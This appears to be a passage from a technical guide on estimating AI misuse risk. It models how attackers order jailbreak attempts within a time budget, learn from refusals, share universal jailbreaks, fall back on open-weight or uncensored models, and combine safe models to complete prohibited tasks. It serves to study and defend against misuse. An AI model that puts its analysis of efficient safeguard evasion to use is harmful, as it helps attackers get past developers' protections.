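The ordering rule does worst when a quick attack uses up hours needed for a better one. An attacker who tries C first has too little time left to try A if the budget is 20 hours, and too little left to try B if it is 80 hours.

Choosing the best set of attacks is a knapsack problem, like deciding which items to pack in a bag of limited size. The attacker wants to minimise the chance that every chosen attack fails, which is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over those attacks. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each attack has a fixed value, −ln(1 − pᵢ), and uses cᵢ hours of the budget. The values are about 0.36 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.11 for C. With a budget of 60 hours, B alone is worth more than A and C together.

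*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* poses a similar problem, in which an attacker looks for the greatest expected damage within a cost limit. No known method solves every large knapsack problem quickly, but misuse models usually list only a few attacks. A list of twenty has about a million subsets, which a computer can check in moments.

The ordering rule is still useful once the attacker has chosen the set. With 80 hours, the best set is A and B. Either order has a 0.65 chance of success, but trying A first takes 62 hours on average, compared with 70 for trying B first.

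Between the budgets in the table, extra hours don't raise the chance of success. An attacker with 59 hours has the same 0.37 chance as one with 25. If a new safeguard makes B take 61 hours instead of 60, the chance for an attacker with 60 hours drops from 0.50 to 0.37, while the chance for an attacker with 50 hours doesn't change. A small increase in the time an attack takes can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on how many attackers have budgets close to the time required.

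For the same reason, the analyst should run the sequence for each budget and average the results, rather than run it once with the average budget. Suppose half of the attackers have 20 hours, three in ten have 60 and two in ten have 85. Their average chance of success is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.685, or about 0.44. Their average budget is 45 hours, but an attacker with 45 hours has a 0.37 chance of success.

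Some attackers can exceed the budget on one project if they save on another. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves that when a limit has to hold only on average, a version of Weitzman's rule is optimal again, with every cost multiplied by the same constant. A fraud ring with many separate projects comes close to this case. If it has about 61 hours per project on average, it can plan the whole sequence C, A, B every time and use the hours saved by early successes on projects that run long and fail. Its chance of success per project is 0.685, compared with 0.50 for a person working alone with 61 hours. The ring's advantage is larger if its members can reuse each other's successes.

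### Retries and attacks that open others

Many attackers will return to a method that has already failed. If each retry takes as long as the last try and is no more likely to work, the modeller can treat the tries as separate attacks and use the same ordering rule. Suppose the attacker can try C three times, at 5 hours a try, with chances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The chances per hour are 0.020, 0.010 and 0.004, so the order with the lowest expected time is now C, A, C, B, C. Treating the tries as separate attacks doesn't work if the chances rise with practice, because a poor first try may then be worth making to get a better second one.

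Some attacks are valuable only because they make others possible. Tan and colleagues give an example in which an intruder has two routes to the same target. The first is a single attack that always works but takes 2.5 units of time. The second starts with an attack that always works and takes 1 unit. The intruder can then make twenty more attacks, each of which takes 0.1 units and succeeds 10% of the time. The intruder wants to succeed early, so a success at time T is worth e⁻ᵀ.

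The intruder has to take the opening step of the second route only once, and the best policy that allows for this is worth 0.177. An analyst who lists that route as twenty separate paths, each with its own copy of the opening step, would conclude that the slow, certain route is best. That route is worth only 0.082, so the analyst would underestimate what the intruder could achieve by more than half.

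For networks built this way from alternatives and successive steps, Tan and colleagues prove that the best policy is still an index rule. The intruder scores each available control and always tries the highest-scoring one. The discounting in their model suits an attacker who is in a hurry or faces a steady risk of detection each hour, but not one with a fixed number of hours, who may need the knapsack calculation instead. Following earlier work by Ling and others, they also warn that a defender who assumes a simple-minded attacker can put the defences in the wrong places.

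Plausible shortcuts for ordering attacks have failed before. Ünlüyurt reports that Azaiez and Bier claimed in 2007 to have the optimal order for attacking a system of nested alternatives and successive steps, but that their method can produce arbitrarily bad orders. He also reports that the one-success problem becomes computationally hard when the tests are not independent. Modellers should therefore check any shortcut against the full backward calculation on a small case.

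### One success or many

Some projects need several separate successes. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) states the general problem: there are n independent tests with known costs and chances, and the tester pays for them one at a time until it is clear whether at least k will succeed. An attacker in this position should also give up as soon as too few attacks remain. With a budget of 85 hours and the cheapest order in each case, the three attacks give:

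| Successes needed | Chance of getting them | Expected hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 8.8 |

When the attacker needs two successes, they try C and A first, which takes 25 hours in total. They give up if both fail, which happens 63% of the time, and are finished if both succeed, which happens 3% of the time. B is worth trying only in the other 34% of cases, when exactly one attack has succeeded.

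If all three must succeed, one failure ends the project, so the attacker should find out early and cheaply whether it will fail. The best order is by cost divided by probability of failure, lowest first. *Research Directions in Automated Pentesting* (Sarraute, 2011) applies this rule to groups of penetration-test steps that must all succeed. Here the rule happens to give C, A, B again.

Expected spending falls as the project gets harder, because most attackers give up sooner. Low average spending can therefore mean that a project is nearly hopeless rather than easy. The budget needed for a given chance of success rises with difficulty. An attacker needs 5 hours for a 10% chance when one success is enough. When the project needs two successes, 65 hours give only a 5% chance, and the attacker needs 80 hours to pass 10%.

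Large projects may need dozens of answers. In the earlier example of the fraudster's chatbot, each try takes twenty minutes and has a 2% chance of working, so one answer takes 50 tries on average, or nearly 17 hours. Forty answers, each needing its own success, take an average of 2,000 tries, or about 670 hours.

Luck also matters much less in the larger project. Someone whose budget covers only half the tries needed on average still has a 40% chance of getting one answer, but less than one chance in 10,000 of getting all forty. A project that needs many separate successes therefore has something close to a minimum budget, and people below it almost never succeed.

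Clymer and colleagues represent this kind of project with E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. They assume that the attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as someone using the system without safeguards. This simplifies the calculation, but an attacker who can skip the hardest requests, or find those answers elsewhere, needs less time than E(r) implies.

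In the example with separate successes, E(r) rises by about 17 hours with every answer. With a universal jailbreak, E(r) is large for the first answer and rises very little after that. If a 20-hour search has a 10% chance of success, finding a universal jailbreak takes 200 hours on average, about as long as getting twelve separate answers. Searching is therefore faster on average for an attacker who needs forty answers, but not for one who needs three. With 100 hours, the attacker who needs forty can make five searches, which give a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Spending the same 100 hours on separate answers would yield about six.

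Safeguards also affect these two approaches differently. Halving the chance per try to 1% doubles the time needed to get forty separate answers to more than 1,300 hours. But if a universal jailbreak is as easy to find as before, the attacker with 100 hours still has a 41% chance of finding one. The model must therefore include both approaches and let the attacker choose the better one for the budget and the number of answers needed.

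Which approach is cheaper depends heavily on the AI system. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. Finding one by random search with their toolkit cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows only that those two models withstood the attacks in their collection. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak for $58 can reuse it, so a project that needs forty answers costs almost the same as a project that needs one.

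## Represent what the attacker does not know

The attacker in the three-attack example knew each attack's chance of success in advance and could tell at once whether an attack had worked. Real attackers know less. They don't know which attacks will work, because they cannot see how strong the safeguards are. They don't know whether the developer has noticed them, since a developer may watch an account for days before banning it. And when an attack produces an answer, they may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

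The model needs to represent these gaps separately because attackers learn about each in a different way. They learn about the safeguards from refusals, and they learn from a ban that the developer has noticed them. But they may not discover a wrong answer until weeks later, when the work based on it fails.

### Decisions based on beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes someone who must act without seeing the true state. The attacker sees only signals, such as a refusal, a ban or a convincing answer. He uses them to update his belief, which is the probability he assigns to each possible state, and bases his next action on that belief.

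*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* sets out an intruder's problem in this form, with the signals, called observations, added to an ordinary Markov decision process. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the chance that action a moves the system from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a) the chance that the attacker then sees signal o. If his belief gives state s the probability b(s), his new belief is

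b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / k

where k is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In words, he works out where his action could have led, then gives more weight to the states that make the signal likely.

The attacker needs only his current belief to act optimally, as *Using POMDP-based Approach to Address Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation for Self-Protecting Software* (2023) notes. The analyst can therefore work backwards from the end as before, using the belief in place of whatever the attacker cannot see.

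POMDPs soon become too large to solve. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that Sarraute and colleagues therefore had to split a network into separate problems, one for each target machine. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (2021) points out that assuming the attacker sees everything, which would avoid this difficulty, underestimates the cost of attacking and tends towards false alarms. A misuse model can usually stay small enough to solve, because two or three levels of safeguard strength capture most of what an attacker learns from failure.

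### Learning from failure

Suppose a safeguard is either weak or strong, with equal probability. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.4 against a weak safeguard and 0.02 against a strong one. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, if the safeguard is weak and 0.98⁵, or 0.904, if it is strong. After five failures, the probability that the safeguard is weak is 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.904), or about 0.08.

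| Failures so far | Probability that the safeguard is weak | Chance that the next attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An analyst who treats the attacks as independent keeps using 0.21 for each one and calculates the chance of at least one success in ten attacks as 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or 0.91. But the failures are correlated because they share a cause, and the true chance is 0.59, the average of 0.99 for the weak safeguard and 0.18 for the strong one.

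For a project that needs several successes, treating the attacks as independent instead underestimates the chance of success. The chance of at least five successes in ten attacks is about 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the safeguard is weak, but assuming independence gives only 4%.

Different attackers' results are also correlated, because they all face the same safeguard. If 100 people each make ten attacks, the expected number who succeed at least once is 59, but the actual number will be close to either 99 or 18, depending on the safeguard. A risk estimate should report both cases, because a developer who plans for 59 will be badly wrong in either one.

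Learning also determines when the attacker gives up. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours and success is worth 100 hours to him. Another attack is worth making only while he estimates its chance of success at more than 10%, so he quits after three failures. If the safeguard is weak, 22% of attackers quit even though their next attack would have had a 40% chance of success. If it is strong, they spend an average of 29 hours for a 6% chance of success, whereas an attacker who knew it was strong would not have started.

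The model needs two sets of probabilities, because the attacker's belief about his chance of success determines how many attacks he makes, while the true chance determines how many work. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 15% chance that the safeguard is weak gives his first attack a less than 8% chance of working, so he never tries, however weak the safeguard really is. A reputation for strong safeguards therefore protects a developer until somebody shows that the safeguards are weak.

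When the attacker has no particular levels of strength in mind, the analyst can represent his belief as a count of imagined past results. The 2023 paper on self-protecting software uses such counts for a defender who does not know how likely each outcome is, and the method works as well for an attacker. The fraudster's guess that one try in ten works might count as one success and nine failures. After thirty real failures, his estimate falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, close to the true 2%. If he held the same guess more firmly, as ten successes and ninety failures, his estimate after those thirty failures would still be 10 in 130, or nearly 8%. Surveys of what attackers expect should therefore also ask how sure they are.

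### Has the defender noticed?

An attacker whose account still works can't be sure that the developer hasn't noticed him. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of attracting the developer's attention, and he makes ten in a day. By evening, there is a 65% chance that the developer has noticed him. If the developer bans half of the noticed accounts overnight and his still works in the morning, the chance that he has been noticed is still 48%. He doesn't know whether it is best to carry on, wait or abandon the account. His next refusal is also harder to interpret, because the attack may be a poor one or the developer may have tightened the filters on his account.

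The best evidence on how suspicion changes attackers' behaviour comes from network intrusion. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa study, in which professional red-team hackers spent two days attacking copies of the same simulated network. Some copies contained decoys, which are fake machines that raise an alarm when touched, and the researchers warned some participants that there might be deception. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that the study had 130 participants and that those who knew about the deception took much longer before doing anything. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), citing Ferguson-Walter's thesis on the study, reports that participants who faced decoys without a warning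 set off significantly more decoy alerts.

A misuse model should include two effects of suspicion. A wary attacker spends more hours on each attack but is less likely to be caught during it. We don't know which effect is larger for chatbot users, because they have no network to explore and may lose only an account if caught.

### When the attacker cannot check the answer

Someone who asks for a fraudulent message can read it and judge whether it is good enough, but a novice who asks for help in an unfamiliar technical field often cannot judge the answer. Clymer and colleagues point out that wrong information delays a novice's project.

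Suppose an attack produces a correct answer 2% of the time, a convincing but wrong one 4% of the time, and nothing useful otherwise. An expert who can spot wrong answers and makes up to fifty attacks has a 64% chance of getting the correct one. A novice who acts on the first convincing answer has a 95% chance of getting one, but only a third of these answers are correct, so his chance of having the right one is 32%. On average, he will act on two wrong answers for every correct one. If he takes four weeks to discover each mistake, he loses eight weeks per correct answer, probably far more time than the attacks themselves take.

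Red-team tests can easily miss this cost, because the testers usually get quick feedback. Clymer and colleagues give three rules for scoring the answers that testers extract:

- The developer doesn't tell testers what the correct answer contains and penalises them heavily for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic rule, and it gives the lowest estimate of risk.
- The developer doesn't tell testers the answer but lets them submit without penalty, at most once every five minutes to discourage guessing. Clymer and colleagues choose this rule for their main example and say that Anthropic used it in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.
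- The developer tells testers the correct answer in advance and lets them submit without penalty. This is the easiest task for the testers, so it gives the highest estimate of risk. The developer has to forbid them from simply getting the system to repeat an answer that they have supplied.

The two rules that withhold the answer work only if the testers don't know it. In a long-running evaluation, testers eventually get requests they have already fulfilled. Developers may also replace dangerous questions with harmless substitutes, whose answers testers can sometimes find elsewhere. Telling all testers the answer removes this problem but makes the evaluation less realistic.

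The choice of rule can matter more than the strength of the safeguard. In the example above, two wrong answers delay the novice by eight weeks, but under the five-minute rule they delay a tester by about ten minutes. The five-minute rule is therefore a cautious choice for a developer who wants an upper limit on risk, but it is unsuitable for a central estimate. A developer could instead count the wrong submissions and add a few weeks for each, but testers who can guess without penalty will guess more than a careful novice would, making the added time too long and the estimate of risk too low.

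### Models of imperfect attackers

So far the attacker has made the best possible use of what he knows. This gives him the highest chance of success possible with his information and budget. It does not always cause the most harm, because an attacker who pursues his own gain is not trying to maximise the defender's loss.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a defender who places decoys in a network and an attacker who picks a target. The defender did worst against a moderately confused attacker. Planning for some confusion gave the defender results 46% to 175% better than planning for a flawless opponent. The paper attributes most of this advantage to the standard method's assumption that an attacker who is indifferent between targets will choose the one that suits the defender. The percentages do not carry over to chatbot safeguards, which involve no such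 choice between decoys, but the assumption is worth checking for in any model where an attacker can be indifferent between options.

Another approach limits how deeply the attacker reasons about the developer's plans. A level-0 attacker does not consider them. A level-1 attacker assumes that the developer is not thinking strategically and chooses the best response, while a level-2 attacker expects the developer to be planning against simple attackers. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. In a related version called cognitive hierarchy, each player expects a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) uses this version to study cyber defence, but its 80 human participants played only defenders, so it offers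 no evidence about how deeply attackers reason. Limited depth matters most when the developer responds during the attacker's project. If the safeguards stay fixed, level-1 and level-2 attackers may behave identically.

Noisy choice, or quantal response, allows for mistakes directly. An attacker who values option j at Uⱼ chooses it with probability

qⱼ = exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where λ measures how reliably he picks the better option. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes close to always choosing the best. With two options whose values differ by one point, he picks the better one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is plausible. But λ depends on the units, so an analyst cannot take a value from a game scored in points and apply it to an attacker who is counting dollars or hours.

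### Probabilities for the attacker's choices

Adversarial risk analysis starts from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) traces the method to a 2009 paper by Insua and colleagues, and explains that it drops game theory's usual assumption that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs. Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts: the outcome once both sides have acted; the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources; and how the attacker makes decisions.

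The defender turns this uncertainty into probabilities by simulation. She draws a set of goals, beliefs and resources for an imaginary attacker, works out what that attacker would do, and repeats the process many times. Her probability for an action is the share of imaginary attackers who choose it.

In the weak-or-strong example, suppose the developer has no idea how likely attackers think it is that the safeguard is weak, so it draws each attacker's probability uniformly between 0 and 1. Each attack still takes 10 hours and success is still worth 100. An attacker starts only if his probability that the safeguard is weak is above 0.21, so 79% of attackers make at least one attack. If every attack fails, 46% of all attackers go on to a fourth attack and about 3% to an eleventh. All the simulated attackers follow the same rule, but a few persist much longer than the rest because they began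 nearly certain that the safeguard was weak.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the same idea to a company that chooses its protections and an attacker who observes them before deciding what to do. The method still requires judgement. Banks and colleagues call the probabilities of the opponent's choices the hardest quantity to obtain in practice, and in a level-2 analysis the defender must also guess what the attacker thinks the defender believes.

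Adversarial risk analysis with a simple, noisy decision rule is the best choice for most misuse estimates. It lets the analyst vary the attacker's budget and beliefs together, and it makes each guess explicit. Modelling deeper reasoning by the attacker is worthwhile only where the attacker's expectations about bans or repairs would change the result.

### Experiments with human attackers

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest experiment here, in which 547 people played a total of 11,102 rounds of an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport. In the basic version, three guards protected eight targets. Players saw each target's reward, penalty and chance of being guarded, then chose a target to attack.

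The estimated λ was 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. At those values, if two targets differed by one point, the online workers would choose the better one 68% of the time and the unit members 71%. Defences designed for a noisy attacker did better against the unit members than defences designed for a perfectly rational one in all 22 versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

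However, the successful defences used a different formula, in which Nguyen and colleagues replaced the standard expected value of each target with a weighted sum of the guard probability, the reward and the penalty. In a separate test on 100 versions of the game, the new formula matched the players' choices in 51% and the standard one in 8%. The λ values come from the standard formula, so they give a rough comparison of two groups but are not a good basis for predicting choices. A rival method that only limits the damage from unexpected choices also did fairly well against the experts. It was significantly better in three versions, significantly worse in six and not clearly different in the other thirteen.

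Players of that game knew all the probabilities, but attackers often have to find their own way, as participants did in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 people who had passed a cybersecurity test two days to steal data from a simulated small business, where only 13 of the 38 machines were on the route that worked. For some participants, the researchers added misleading cues meant to trigger common biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) illustrates this fallacy with an intruder who keeps attacking a protected file of little value because of the time already spent on it.

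In the main comparison, the group without misleading cues aimed 67.8% of its commands at machines on the working route, compared with 49.5% for the group with them (p = 0.003). The misled group also set off more alarms. But the two groups took part months apart, and most participants in both groups got no further than the second of twelve stages. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from bias, because a false clue also wastes a rational intruder's time if he cannot tell it from a real one.

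Bias can help the defender, but it can also make an attacker more dangerous. In the weak-or-strong example, an attacker who follows the sensible rule stops after three failures and succeeds 42% of the time. One who keeps going because of the hours he has already lost, and makes ten attacks, succeeds 59% of the time, though he wastes more time on average.

### How knowledge spreads between attackers

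Attackers can learn from each other's results as well as their own. In the same example, one reliable report that an attack has worked raises a reader's probability of "weak" from 0.50 to 0.95, and the chance that their first attack works from 0.21 to 0.38. Readers who would have quit after three failures now carry on. Reports of failure have the opposite effect, and anyone who believes a report of ten failed attacks will not start. Rumours have less influence because people also claim successes they never had.

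Sharing a method changes much more than sharing a report, because the next person does not have to search. Suppose 1,000 people a year each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and one finder in ten posts it publicly. If nobody shared, an average of one person a year would have a working method. With sharing, there is a 9.5% chance each year that somebody posts the jailbreak. All 1,000 people then have it, provided it keeps working and everyone sees it. This raises the expected number of people with a working method to nearly 100 a year, and almost all of that increase comes from the roughly one year in ten when somebody posts.

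The model should contain a single shared state, "a working method is public", that changes every attacker's options at once. Slightly raising each attacker's chance of success would get the average right but hide the bad years. Knowledge passed on within a group, as in the Boko Haram training sessions, needs a similar state for that group. Sharing can also help when most members can't verify an answer, since one member with the right expertise can check it for the others.

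Clymer and colleagues treat misuse attempts as independent in their basic calculation, but use a separate simulation to model a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and the jailbreak removes the protection for all of them on a chosen day. In their example, the yearly risk crosses the acceptable threshold three months after the jailbreak, because projects already under way still need time to finish. The three-month figure is not a measurement and depends on the example's inputs. They also assume that the jailbreak's release doesn't affect how many people start projects or when. If the news attracted new attackers, the risk could cross the threshold sooner.

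## Include the attacker's fallback options

An attacker whose attacks on one system all fail usually has something else to try. The quality of that alternative affects how long he keeps attacking, how much harm he does afterwards, and how much of the harm the developer can prevent. The model should therefore include a value and a cost for each fallback, in the same unit as those for the attacks.

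| Fallback | What it costs the attacker | Likely effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | A new account, plus any attacks it takes | Little change if the model is as good |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | Hardware or a paid host, and some skill | Lower if the model is weaker, with no account for a developer to ban |
| Several models combined | Extra work | Can exceed what any one of them would allow |
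| Human help | Money, and the risk of an informer | Can be higher, since an expert can check the answers |
| Ordinary search | Hours of reading | Little change where a web page is enough, lower where the task needs coaching |
| A lesser harm | Usually little | Lower, but not zero |
| Giving up | Nothing | None, unless the attacker comes back later |

Boko Haram's intermediaries and the operators behind the Takaichi campaign, both described earlier, appear to have switched tools in this way.

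### When an attack is worth trying

Let F be the value of the best fallback after subtracting its cost. An attack that costs c and yields a prize worth V with chance p leaves the attacker with V if it works and F if it fails. It is worth trying when

pV + (1 − p)F − c > F

which rearranges to

V − c/p > F

The left-hand side is the index used earlier to rank the three attacks. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) adds that the attacker should stop once he holds something worth more than the index of every remaining attack.

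Suppose the chatbot's full help is worth 150 hours of work to the attacker in the three-attack example, and he has time for everything. His fallback is a weaker model that takes 10 hours to set up and provides help worth 45 hours, so F is 35 hours.

| Attack | Index | No fallback | Fallback worth 45 hours | Fallback worth 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | Tries it | Tries it | Skips it |
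| A | 83 | Tries it | Tries it | Skips it |
| B | 30 | Tries it | Skips it | Skips it |
| Chance of full help | | 0.685 | 0.37 | 0 |

Once C and A have failed, trying B is worth an expected 32.5 hours to him (half of 150, plus half of 35, minus the 60 hours that B takes). Switching to the weaker model straight away is worth 35 hours, so he does that instead. His chance of getting full help therefore drops from 0.685 to 0.37, although the developer has not improved the safeguards.

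If the fallback is worth 120 hours and still takes 10 to use, F is 110 and no attack is worth trying. The attacker never uses the chatbot, so the developer records no misuse by him, but the harm may rise. Suppose his project has a 30% chance of success with full help, 24% with the better fallback and 9% with the weaker one. With the weaker fallback, his overall chance is 0.37 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.09, or about 17%. With the better one, it is 24%. Recorded misuse can drop because the safeguards are deterring people or because a better alternative has appeared, and a developer cannot tell which from its own records.

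The fallback also determines which repairs are worth making. Repairing B does not affect the attacker with the 45-hour fallback, because he never tries B. Blocking both C and A cuts his chance of success from 17% to 9%. No repair to the chatbot affects the attacker with the 120-hour fallback.

Some fallbacks can also fail, and the attacker may try them before he has run out of attacks on the first chatbot. Suppose another company's model would give him help worth 120 hours, and a 10-hour attack on it has a 40% chance of working. Its index is 120 − 10/0.4 = 95, which puts it between C and A. With the 45-hour fallback still available, he tries C, then the other company's model, and returns to the first chatbot to try A only if both fail. His chance of full help from the first chatbot is now about 0.26.

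People with a dependable fallback may still try a cheap long shot first. In Weitzman's example, a company is choosing which of two production processes to develop first. The safe one costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The risky one costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The safe process is worth far more on its own, but the best plan is to try the risky one first, because the company can still develop the safe one if it fails. An attacker who can run a decent open-weight model can reason the same way about a cheap attack on a much better chatbot.

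Weitzman lists several things his rule leaves out, including two that matter here, a binding time limit and options whose results are related. An attacker with only 25 hours could try C and A, but he would have no time left to set up the weaker model. He does better to try C and then go straight to the fallback, which leaves him a 0.10 chance of full help.

The attacker also quits sooner when the results of his attempts are related. In the earlier weak-or-strong example, a fallback worth 35 hours makes him quit after two failures instead of three.

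### How good the substitutes are

Timm and colleagues tested several models and found that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them. They warn that terrorists who are refused by one model could look for another that will help.

Refusals also vary by subject. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) on a test that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, were the safest. Two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

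Each request in that test got a single try, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. The average across 27 models is also a poor measure of an attacker's options, because he needs only one model that is both willing and good enough. A willing model is cheap to obtain if its weights are open. Hadley cites earlier work that cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1% for less than $200, and notes that altered copies circulate freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

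Whether an open model is good enough depends on the task. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical biological knowledge in which the company's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model.

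In offensive cybersecurity, the gap was much wider in July 2026. Hadley describes a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack. The most capable American systems averaged 28.5. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month. To an attacker who needs the whole sequence, a model that usually stops halfway may be worth much less than 60% as much as the better one. The analyst should therefore value a fallback by how much it would help the attacker's project, not by its benchmark score.

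The largest open models are also expensive to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Hadley agrees that a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for home hardware, but he points out that someone with the means could run an altered copy as a service open to anyone with an account. A lone attacker could then pay for a subscription instead of a server room, so the threat model should treat the appearance of such a service as a possible event with its own probability.

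Closed systems can keep some advantage even when an open model is equally capable. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who can run a model at one token (a short piece of text) per second, while the developer runs the same model at a hundred. The developer may also connect the model to tools or private data the attacker lacks.

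Developers can repair or withdraw a closed model, but they cannot recall published weights, so the attacker's best open fallback can only improve. An analyst estimating the risk of a two-year deployment should raise the fallback's value over that period, because an open model may match today's closed one well before the two years are up.

### What search and open models already supply

Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to complete most of the tasks in existing tests. Most of the models they tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of one widely used test. A developer whose system answers such questions has broken its own policy, but may have added almost nothing to the harm.

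Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses is a harder test, built from questions that safeguarded models refuse and weak open models get wrong. It measures uplift as the share of questions an attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model answers correctly alone. This is narrower than uplift in expected harm, but it also compares the attacker's results with a fallback.

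Hadley's group made a similar comparison with search. They used software to collect what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time, then graded how much the AI models' answers added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this material. Search is therefore not always an equal substitute for a model, but one such answer does not show how often a model would help, and the result depends heavily on how well the software searched.

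### Several models combined

An attacker can also combine a safeguarded model with an unsafeguarded one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, completed none alone, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, completed about 3%. Together they completed 43%. Combining models also helped in the paper's other experiments, which used different pairs. On 130 hacking tasks, the best pair completed about 22%, compared with 11% for the better of its two models alone.

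In the successful combinations, Claude never had to produce a prohibited answer, so its safeguards did not fail. Attacks on Claude alone could have a success rate of zero while access to Claude still raised the attacker's overall success rate by 40 percentage points. The analyst should therefore list the combination as a separate option, with its own cost and chance of success. Listing only attacks on the closed model and uses of the open one would leave out the most productive option.

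How much an attacker gains from adding Claude 3 Opus depends on the fallback model. Mistral 7B, another open model, completed 24% of the flawed-code tasks alone and 50% with Claude. That gain of about 25 points is smaller than the gain of about 40 for Llama 2 70B, although the Mistral pair did better overall. GPT-4 graded the code, which is a weaker check than review by a security expert. Brown and colleagues also object that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do not refuse the paper's example hacking tasks. An attacker would not need a second model for those tasks.

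Brown and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with newer models on 50 hard multiple-choice questions in biology. A small open model that could do no better than guess on its own reached about 45% with GPT-5's help. Stronger open models needed less help:

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
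| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5 added 37 points to Llama's score but nothing to Qwen3's. Part of Llama's low score came from refusals, so an attacker who removed its safeguards would start with a higher score and gain less from GPT-5. The gain for Qwen3 may be understated because the test probably favoured it. The test included only questions on which three strong models agreed, one of them a Qwen3 model, and treated their shared answer as correct. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on Qwen3's gain is also about six points. It is still plausible that the closed model adds less as the fallback improves.

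### Evidence on displacement from criminology

Critics of policing and crime prevention have long objected that stopping a crime in one place only moves it to another. Criminologists call this displacement and have measured it much more thoroughly than anyone has for AI misuse.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations. The opposite, a fall in crime outside the project's target, appeared in 27%; criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare displacement to other places with the original reduction in crime, and where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction. The 26% is the share of observations with any displacement, so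 a modeller should not use it as the share of attackers who switch.

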